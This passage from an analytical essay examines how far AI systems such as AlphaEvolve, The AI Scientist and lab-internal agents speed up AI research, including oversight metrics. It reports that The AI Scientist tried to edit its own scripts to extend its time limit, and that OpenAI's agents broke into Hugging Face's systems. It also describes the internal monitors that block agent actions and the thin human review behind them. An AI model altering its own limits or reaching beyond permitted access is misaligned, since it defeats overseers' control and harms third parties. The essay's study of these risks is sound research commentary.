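and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free scores −2.5, because the job would use a quarter of each. A machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.9. Putting the job there would leave 2 processors beside 56 gigabytes of memory, most of which would probably stay unused.

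Google tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it everywhere. Measurements afterwards showed that it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average.

The second saving came from speeding up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. The kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training by cutting them into blocks, and the best block size depends on the matrices and the hardware. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the block size that made the kernel 23% faster on average than it had been with the rule experts wrote, and this cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

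A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that cuts total training time by 1%, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time, so even an instant kernel would have saved no more than about 5%. To speed up training substantially, a search has to improve many parts of it.

AlphaEvolve also sped up another kernel by 32%, for a model Google was already using, and removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future Google chip. The chip designers' other software had independently found the circuit improvement, so the result mainly demonstrated that AlphaEvolve could find it too.

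### What a 1% saving does to a schedule

A 1% cut in training time saves one day on a 100-day run. If Google's computing capacity doubled every year, it would grow by the 0.7% that the company recovered in less than four days. Both savings are worth a great deal of money at Google's size, but they barely change when the next model is ready.

A gain that repeats is different. Suppose some goal requires 20 six-month training runs, one after another, or ten years in total.

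| Effect of the search | Time saved over ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Every run is 1% shorter, once and for all | 5 weeks |
| Each run is 1% shorter than the one before | 1 year |
| The first cut is 1%, and each later cut is a quarter larger than the last | 4 years |

Only the last row of the table shows the kind of acceleration that people fear or hope for from self-improving AI. In that row, the twentieth training run would take two days, so something other than training would become the bottleneck long before then. The table also assumes that training takes up the whole schedule. If it takes up a third, the one-off saving falls from five weeks to 12 days.

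Google's published figures for Gemini belong in the first row, because the company has reported only one cut of 1% and the second row would require a series of them. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that each round of improving AlphaEvolve through its own discoveries takes months. As future work, they suggest training the next Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve achieves, which would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too. A sceptic would expect later savings to shrink as the search removes the obvious waste, though every new chip and model design also creates more.

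The saving in engineers' time may matter more than the 1%. Novikov and colleagues say that tuning the kernel used to take several months of dedicated work and now takes days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the earlier figure as "weeks". If a new chip would otherwise be underused until engineers tuned its kernels, automation could bring a model forward by more than a day. If engineers tune the kernels while other work continues, automation frees them for other jobs but the model arrives on the same date.

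### What Google has reported since

Google DeepMind's one-year review, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. It reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. AlphaEvolve also reduced unnecessary writing of data in Spanner, Google's large database system, by 20%. The review lists safety measures for frontier AI models among the applications, without details, and gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

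Outside companies have reported gains much larger than 1%. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after AlphaEvolve explored nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, according to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026). But the doubling is still a one-off gain, and Klarna's training code had probably received less expert attention than Gemini's. The result also comes from an advertisement, in which Google had an incentive to feature its most satisfied customers.

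The most recent related work is *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026), which describes using teams of agents to improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that a program is correct. This suits a search well because the check is hard to fool.

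### What Google disclosed, and to whom

The white paper by Novikov and colleagues contains the main loop in six lines of simplified code, a sample prompt, the format the models use for their edits, and tests of which parts matter. It also prints the Borg rule in full. Google posted the mathematical results in an online notebook, where anyone can check, for example, that a new arrangement of spheres has no overlaps.

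Google did not release AlphaEvolve's own code, so outsiders could run the system only when Google gave them access, which it did in stages. Before the announcement, mathematicians including Terence Tao suggested problems and advised on how to pose them. In the announcement, Google said it planned an early access programme for selected academics. In December 2025, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google Cloud customers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory got early access through a partnership with the US Department of Energy. On 9 July 2026, AlphaEvolve became a product that "any Google Cloud customer can run against their own code" (InfoQ, *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, 2026).

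Even these customers don't get the search code. Their computers request candidate programs from Google, score them, and send the scores back, so Google can still cut off a customer.

The order of events resembles the staged release of GPT-2, but OpenAI explained its caution, while Google made no public safety case for withholding the code. Neither the white paper's discussion nor the announcement gives any reason for the decision, so Google's motives can only be inferred. Commercial motives seem more likely than safety concerns, because a company that feared misuse or an earlier AGI would probably not have described the method so fully on the first day and then sold access to it. Google may also have withheld the code because software built around one company's internal systems can take a lot of work to prepare for anyone else.

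Without the code, researchers outside Google could not run AlphaEvolve and another method on the same budget, so they had to compare their results with Google's published scores. Even with the code, they could not have checked the 0.7% or 1% figures, because those depend on Google's data centres and on Gemini.

### How quickly others rebuilt it

On 15 May 2025, one day after the AlphaEvolve announcement, Asankhaya Sharma, a programmer who posts as codelion, opened a public repository for a copy called OpenEvolve, according to the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms. Five days later he announced a working version in *OpenEvolve* (2025), with two examples in which he said he had replicated AlphaEvolve's results. In *Show HN* (codelion, 2025), posted the same day, he wrote that he had followed the approach in Google's paper to see whether he could reproduce its results. Hu and colleagues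 had argued in 2024 that anyone with paid access to a good model could program a powerful search, and Sharma's speed supports their claim.

On its page on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software, the OpenEvolve project later claimed to have matched the published result for 26 circles after 460 generations. It also claimed a 2.8-fold speed-up of a kernel, though over a basic version rather than one written by experts.

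The Japanese company Sakana AI released a stronger rival in September 2025. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) complained in *ShinkaEvolve* that existing systems were closed and needed thousands of attempts. Their system, which anyone can use, beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing after trying about 150 programs. It saves attempts by rejecting new programs that are nearly identical to old ones, and by learning during the run which of several companies' models suggests the best edits. Its rule for choosing parents is modelled on the DGM's. The search did worst when every attempt started from the initial program, which agrees with Google's result that building on earlier discoveries helps.

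Lange and colleagues also used ShinkaEvolve to search for agent designs. For each problem from a difficult school mathematics competition, an agent could make up to ten calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. The best design used seven calls, with three "experts" writing solutions, three reviewers checking them, and an "editor" combining the results. It beat simple voting and helped on problems from a later year and with stronger models.

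Another of their experiments was about training AI models. Many large models contain numerous sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. During training, developers add a penalty to stop the model from relying on the same few experts. ShinkaEvolve started from a standard penalty and added a term that takes effect only when an expert is hardly used. The search used a small model and took 30 rounds. On a model with 2.7 billion parameters, which is still small, the new penalty did consistently better than the standard one. So within four months an open tool was improving a part of model training, if only slightly. The paper's ethics statement discusses who can afford the tool but not what faster AI research might lead to.

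*CodeEvolve* (2025), another open system, followed in October. It equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It also beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine when all had equal budgets. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which described further work with AlphaEvolve in November, listed three open systems that had followed the original.

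The open systems still lacked Google's realistic simulator of its data centres, the chips on which Gemini trains, and enough computing power to spend many hours testing one program, none of which a white paper could supply. ShinkaEvolve's four sets of experiments did not include matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve's best-known result. Like AlphaEvolve, the open systems work only with a numerical score, and people have to write the function that computes it.

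### What withholding the code achieved

The dates allow a rough estimate of the delay.

| What outsiders had | Time after Google described the method |
| --- | --- |
| A working copy with two replicated examples | 6 days |
| A better answer to one of the published problems | About 4 months |
| Results as good or better on five of nine problems | About 5 months |
| Access to AlphaEvolve itself for any Google Cloud customer | 14 months |

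Withholding the code therefore delayed a basic version by less than a week and a competitive one by perhaps four or five months. In the simple model used earlier for Clune's essay, delaying the search by four months would delay AGI by an average of six days if search has a 5% chance of being the first route to AGI, and by about 40 days if the chance is one in three. These estimates are too high, because Google kept using AlphaEvolve and other groups were already running their own searches.

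Google seems to have gained more time by keeping quiet about AlphaEvolve's method than by withholding its code. By May 2025 the Borg rule had been in use for over a year, so an early version of AlphaEvolve must have existed by spring 2024. For at least a year, outsiders could not copy the system because they didn't know about it, although Google had published a simpler predecessor, FunSearch, in 2023. Someone who wants to slow the spread of such a method should therefore think hardest about whether to publish a description of it.

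One case isn't enough to show how long withholding code usually delays competitors, partly because nobody knows what would have happened if Google had released its code. Competitors might still have needed months to adapt and improve it, in which case withholding it delayed them by less than four months. Some of their progress also came from newer models rather than from working out what Google had done. The published scores helped too, since a programmer who knows that a total of 2.6358 is possible knows to keep trying after getting a lower one.

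The delay could be longer for other systems, because AlphaEvolve was a famous result from a famous laboratory, with a simple central loop and an unusually clear description. Leahy's failed copy of GPT-2 shows that copying can fail when a result depends on settings the paper leaves out. The record also omits people who tried to copy AlphaEvolve and gave up, and companies that succeeded and said nothing. The public comparisons cover mostly small mathematical and programming problems, so they can't show whether any outsider has matched AlphaEvolve at making the training of a leading model cheaper, which is the work that matters most for AI development.

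## The AI Scientist and the AI laboratories: how much automated research speeds AI up

AlphaEvolve can improve a program only after a person has chosen the problem and written the function that scores solutions. To bring AGI much closer, automated search would also have to speed up the rest of AI research, including deciding what to study and judging the results. In 2024, researchers at Sakana AI, Oxford and the University of British Columbia, including Clune, tried to automate the whole research process.

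### The AI Scientist

*The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a pipeline in which language models generate an idea in machine learning, write code to test it, run the experiments, plot the results and write a full paper. Another model then reviews the paper using the guidelines of a standard machine-learning conference. Each paper cost about $15. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds that such a pipeline could later imitate a scientific community by building an archive of findings for use in new papers. That would make it an open-ended search of the kind Clune had in mind.

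The researchers ran the code in a sealed environment with a time limit on each run. When an experiment took too long, the system sometimes tried to edit its own scripts to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

The next version, in 2025, no longer needed a code template written by people. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team entered three of the system's papers in a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where the reviewers did not know who had written each paper. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported a greater success with its system Zochi, which had a paper accepted into the main proceedings of a language-research conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

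Kirgis and colleagues think acceptance by reviewers is weak evidence. In 2014 and 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the organisers had repeated the process. A developer can also submit many cheap papers and mention only the successes. If a poor paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, someone who submits 45 of them at $15 each has a 90% chance of getting at least one accepted, for a total of $675. The AI Scientist team reported all three of its submissions, so this criticism applies less to them, but one acceptance from three workshop submissions doesn't show much about how reliably the system does good research.

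The team released the code of both versions of The AI Scientist. It said it released the second to foster the development of a "transformative technology". That is a good reason only if faster development is good, which is disputed. A better defence, which also applies to Meta Agent Search, is that outsiders could run the pipeline and see its limits.

### Two research questions that nobody had published on

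Kirgis and colleagues proposed a harder test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have seen the answer in training or find it online, and the graders have spent months on the question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resembles what it can handle. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with any company's models. It had six days, $3,000 for model calls, rented processors for experiments, and access to the open internet.

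The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this in advance expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Both authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

The human graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the first run, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the second, it tried and dropped six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind was possible. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and those systems raised many of the same objections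 as the graders. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions, so they may have been too strict. Two papers is also a very small sample, and six days is much less than the original authors spent. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They published the reviews and as many of the logs as they could, so readers can look for bias. Bias probably doesn't explain the main failures, since the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either, although one outside AI tool recommended accepting early versions.

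A more serious objection is that faster AI progress may not require open-ended research. Laboratories may benefit greatly from agents that make code run faster or tune a training run against a fixed score, and agents are already good at those tasks. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended.

Developers might also make progress by using the AI reviewers' judgments as a reward in training, if the reviewers can tell good research from bad. But the reviewers saw only bad papers, so the strict ones may reject everything. Giving them the original papers as well would be an easy way to check.

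### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside the companies. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released some of this evidence, using figures they had collected themselves.

| Company | What it measured | Figure in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
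| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August, under 1% in February |
| Anthropic | Share in which AI at least "collaborates" | Over 90% in August |
| Anthropic | Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times as much in the second quarter |
| Anthropic | Staff estimates of how much Claude multiplies their output | About 4 times in April |
| OpenAI | Agents' running time, in eight-hour days, per day of human work | 3.1 in mid-August |
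| OpenAI | Successful tasks of four to eight hours in which a person had to step in | Over half, in the last six months |

The first two rows use a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5. It rated the work from internal records such as Slack messages, with help from AI. The company acknowledges that this is a risk and that no standard method exists, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

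Neither share says how much faster research goes. If AI handles a fraction f of the work and makes that part s times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

This is Amdahl's law. If f is 26%, even infinitely fast AI would speed up the job by only 35%. If f is 90%, the result depends almost entirely on s. AI that made this work 20% faster would speed up the whole job by 18%, and AI that made it four times faster would speed it up about threefold. Anthropic's index is compatible with either. Anthropic already sees this effect in practice, as Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

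Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, tried to estimate how much the eightfold rise in code speeds up research. If the code is as good and as concise as before, the gain per researcher is more than twofold in all his models. A simple formula shows how an eightfold rise in code can yield a much smaller rise in research output. If output grows with code raised to the power of coding's share of the work, and that share is a third, output grows by a factor of 8<sup>1/3</sup>, or 2. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him. The assumption about the code is also doubtful, because a model may write three lines where a person would write one, which raises the line count without making the code more useful.

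The staff estimates are even weaker evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its size and wording and partly because people are bad at judging such gains. METR also thought the report's argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's own records suggest that the system still depends a fair amount on people, who often had to step in. The figure of 3.1 measures running time, not results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it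 shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Other figures in the post show more clearly where agents help. In January researchers mainly used them to write code, and by August they were also using them to monitor training runs and fix technical problems. One team stopped holding in-person help sessions for researchers because few people came. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents did. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. The company expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

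The companies' figures agree well with Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. Agents do more and more of the engineering, while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. Research is probably going faster as a result, but nobody has published a measurement of how much faster.

### When progress would sustain itself

AI can speed up research without causing progress to accelerate indefinitely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a larger role for AI doesn't show that each round of improvements adds to the ability to make the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong this feedback would have to be for acceleration to be self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue without any growth in the supply of researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

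In their model, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. The savings allow more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

The first term is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (g<sub>A</sub>) divided by the growth rate of research effort (g<sub>R</sub>). Research effort includes people, experiments and AI labour. The researchers assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled every year, so the ratio is 1.

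The last term, ε<sub>C,A</sub>, measures how much a model's capability rises when its algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate the term at 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

The middle term, ε<sub>R,C</sub>, is how much one more point on the index adds to research effort, and almost no direct evidence exists on its size. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

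To estimate the actual value roughly, the researchers used the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside the coding agent Claude Code, and Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and took the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff survey as the end point. That works out to about 9% per point, so they conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

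Even below the threshold, feedback could more than double the effect of a new idea, though it would still die out without new people or chips. At 9% per point, the product of the three terms is about 0.56. One improvement then leads to a second 0.56 times as large, which leads to a third 0.31 times as large as the first, and so on, until the total is about 2.3 times the original improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely too high. Gains for human staff also overstate gains for research, because much of a laboratory's research budget goes on computing. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold.

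The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The researchers cite several estimates of that rate, and the table shows the threshold the formula gives for each, if research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain in research effort needed per point |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5 times (training of small models) | 42% |
| 2.5 times (training of the largest models) | 18% |
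| 3 times (the estimate they use) | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages, a newer estimate) | 7% |

Under the last estimate, a 9% gain would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. That doesn't show that one has begun, because research effort may also be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. But if a 9% gain is enough, the conclusion that the acceleration has not yet begun is a guess that better data could easily overturn.

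Even a loop that passes the test may soon weaken. Suppose that training depends on two processes that each use half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before, and the acceleration would then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, especially where a computer can easily check an improvement, as it could with the small savings AlphaEvolve found for Google. Experiments are another likely bottleneck. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, so a laboratory with many more ideas might have to wait for the chips to test them.

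The loop could also sustain itself in AI research without having much effect in other fields. An AI might become excellent at raising benchmark scores but remain poor at work whose results are hard to check. Clune's argument depends on these skills carrying over to other work, because AGI by definition covers most intellectual tasks. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that general superintelligence would soon follow the automation of AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people target it.

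Forecasts differ widely. In a METR survey in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. His forecast isn't directly comparable with the survey's, because a system might build its successor without doing it much faster than people do.

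### Better designs or better models

Almost none of this acceleration can be confidently credited to agent design. Between February and August, Anthropic's models improved, its agents' tools and instructions presumably did too, and its staff learned to delegate more. The 26% combines the effects of all three changes. In their calculation, Cunningham and colleagues attribute the whole fourfold gain to more capable models because the index is their only measure of what changed.

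The limited direct evidence suggests that better models help more than better harnesses, at least for open-ended research. After the first trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues gave the logs to Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, and asked it to redesign the harness to prevent the failures from recurring. This was a single attempt rather than a full search, but a meta agent does the same job. Fable 5 rewrote rules throughout the harness, basing each change on a single example, and fixed none of the basic problems. Letting the agent's model reason for longer did improve the papers.

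The researchers then repeated the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the harness OpenAI built for its own models. Unlike the first agent, which had mostly used artificial data, this one used real data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and failed in nearly all the same ways. Since the model and the harness changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects, but it suggests that the failures weren't due to one badly made harness.

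Automated search has done better on tasks where results can be scored. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 system, AIDE2, that searches for better versions of an agent that runs machine-learning experiments. An outer loop changes the agent's tools and instructions and keeps the changes that do better on separate benchmarks. They count AIDE2 among the cases in which agents beat human experts at a narrow task. It is the closest thing in this part of the field to Clune's proposal, a search for agents that do AI research. But the improved agent still works towards a fixed score, and OpenAI does not mention this kind of search in its account of its own acceleration.

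A laboratory could measure the contribution of harness design directly by giving the same set of research tasks to February's model and August's model, each in both February's harness and August's harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine team did something similar when it put newer models into its old and new agents. The four sets of runs would show whether improving harnesses, by hand or by search, is worth worrying about.

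### Publishing the speed but not the method

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on how much research their agents do, but say far less about how to build such agents. OpenAI says it will keep publishing while protecting its security and proprietary information, and it wants a law requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Anthropic plans regular updates. According to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, it also plans to place outside evaluators inside the company with access comparable to its own staff's.

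OpenAI published the idea behind GPT-2 but withheld the weights. The new practice better suits a concern about AGI, because competitors can't copy anything from the 26% figure, while governments and safety researchers can use it to judge how much time they have. Clune could have given this kind of warning in his essay without including a research agenda. Competitors may still try harder after seeing the figure, but secrecy may also make them try harder.

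The weakness of this evidence is that companies choose what to reveal. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases". In one example found by Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model called Luna and saved researchers several weeks, but the 81-page safety and capability report for the models doesn't mention this work.

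Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that would help most: how fast algorithms are improving inside the laboratories, how research budgets divide between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest a cheap survey to find out which input is holding research back. Managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. None of this would reveal a method, though a company might object that rivals could learn about its strategy from its budget.

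Published figures could also help people decide whether to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that OpenAI described its acceleration. Anthropic had already asked for a way to verify a worldwide pause. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown, and President Trump rejected new rules.

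A partial slowdown of AI research can be hard to achieve. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused part of its training. In August, it restricted work on its strongest model, Astra, because of signs that the model might have dangerous hacking skills. The computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A rule that covers one model may therefore do little to slow research as a whole, including searches for agent designs, which can run on almost any good model.

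### Whether safety research keeps up

Tools that speed up capability research can also speed up safety research. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher, but adds that it can't assume safety will keep pace. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) want companies to track whether automation helps capability more than safety and whether people can still oversee the work.

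One experiment shows that agents can do at least some safety research. Kirgis and colleagues describe an automated researcher, built by Wen and others in 2026, in which agents work in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision. This is the problem of training a strong model with guidance from a weaker one, which stands in for people guiding an AI more capable than themselves. The agents did better than people who worked on the problem for a limited time, but their results could be scored by the strong model's performance after training. Working out whether a model is hiding its aims, or what unforeseen problems could arise, is closer to the open-ended research on which agents failed.

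According to Anthropic's figures, about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in one week of July. Safety's share of the AI-driven part was higher, at about 12%. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports Anthropic's warning that computing power is an imperfect measure, since safety research can take a lot of people's time without using many chips. A single week also can't show whether safety's share is rising.

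The number of human reviewers also limits oversight. In August about 30,000 agents were running at any time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of the billion decisions the company analysed. A second monitor flags about 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reach a person. If the number of agents grows tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, people will see one flagged record in 20,000 instead of one in 2,000, and the company will depend even more on AI systems to judge which records matter.
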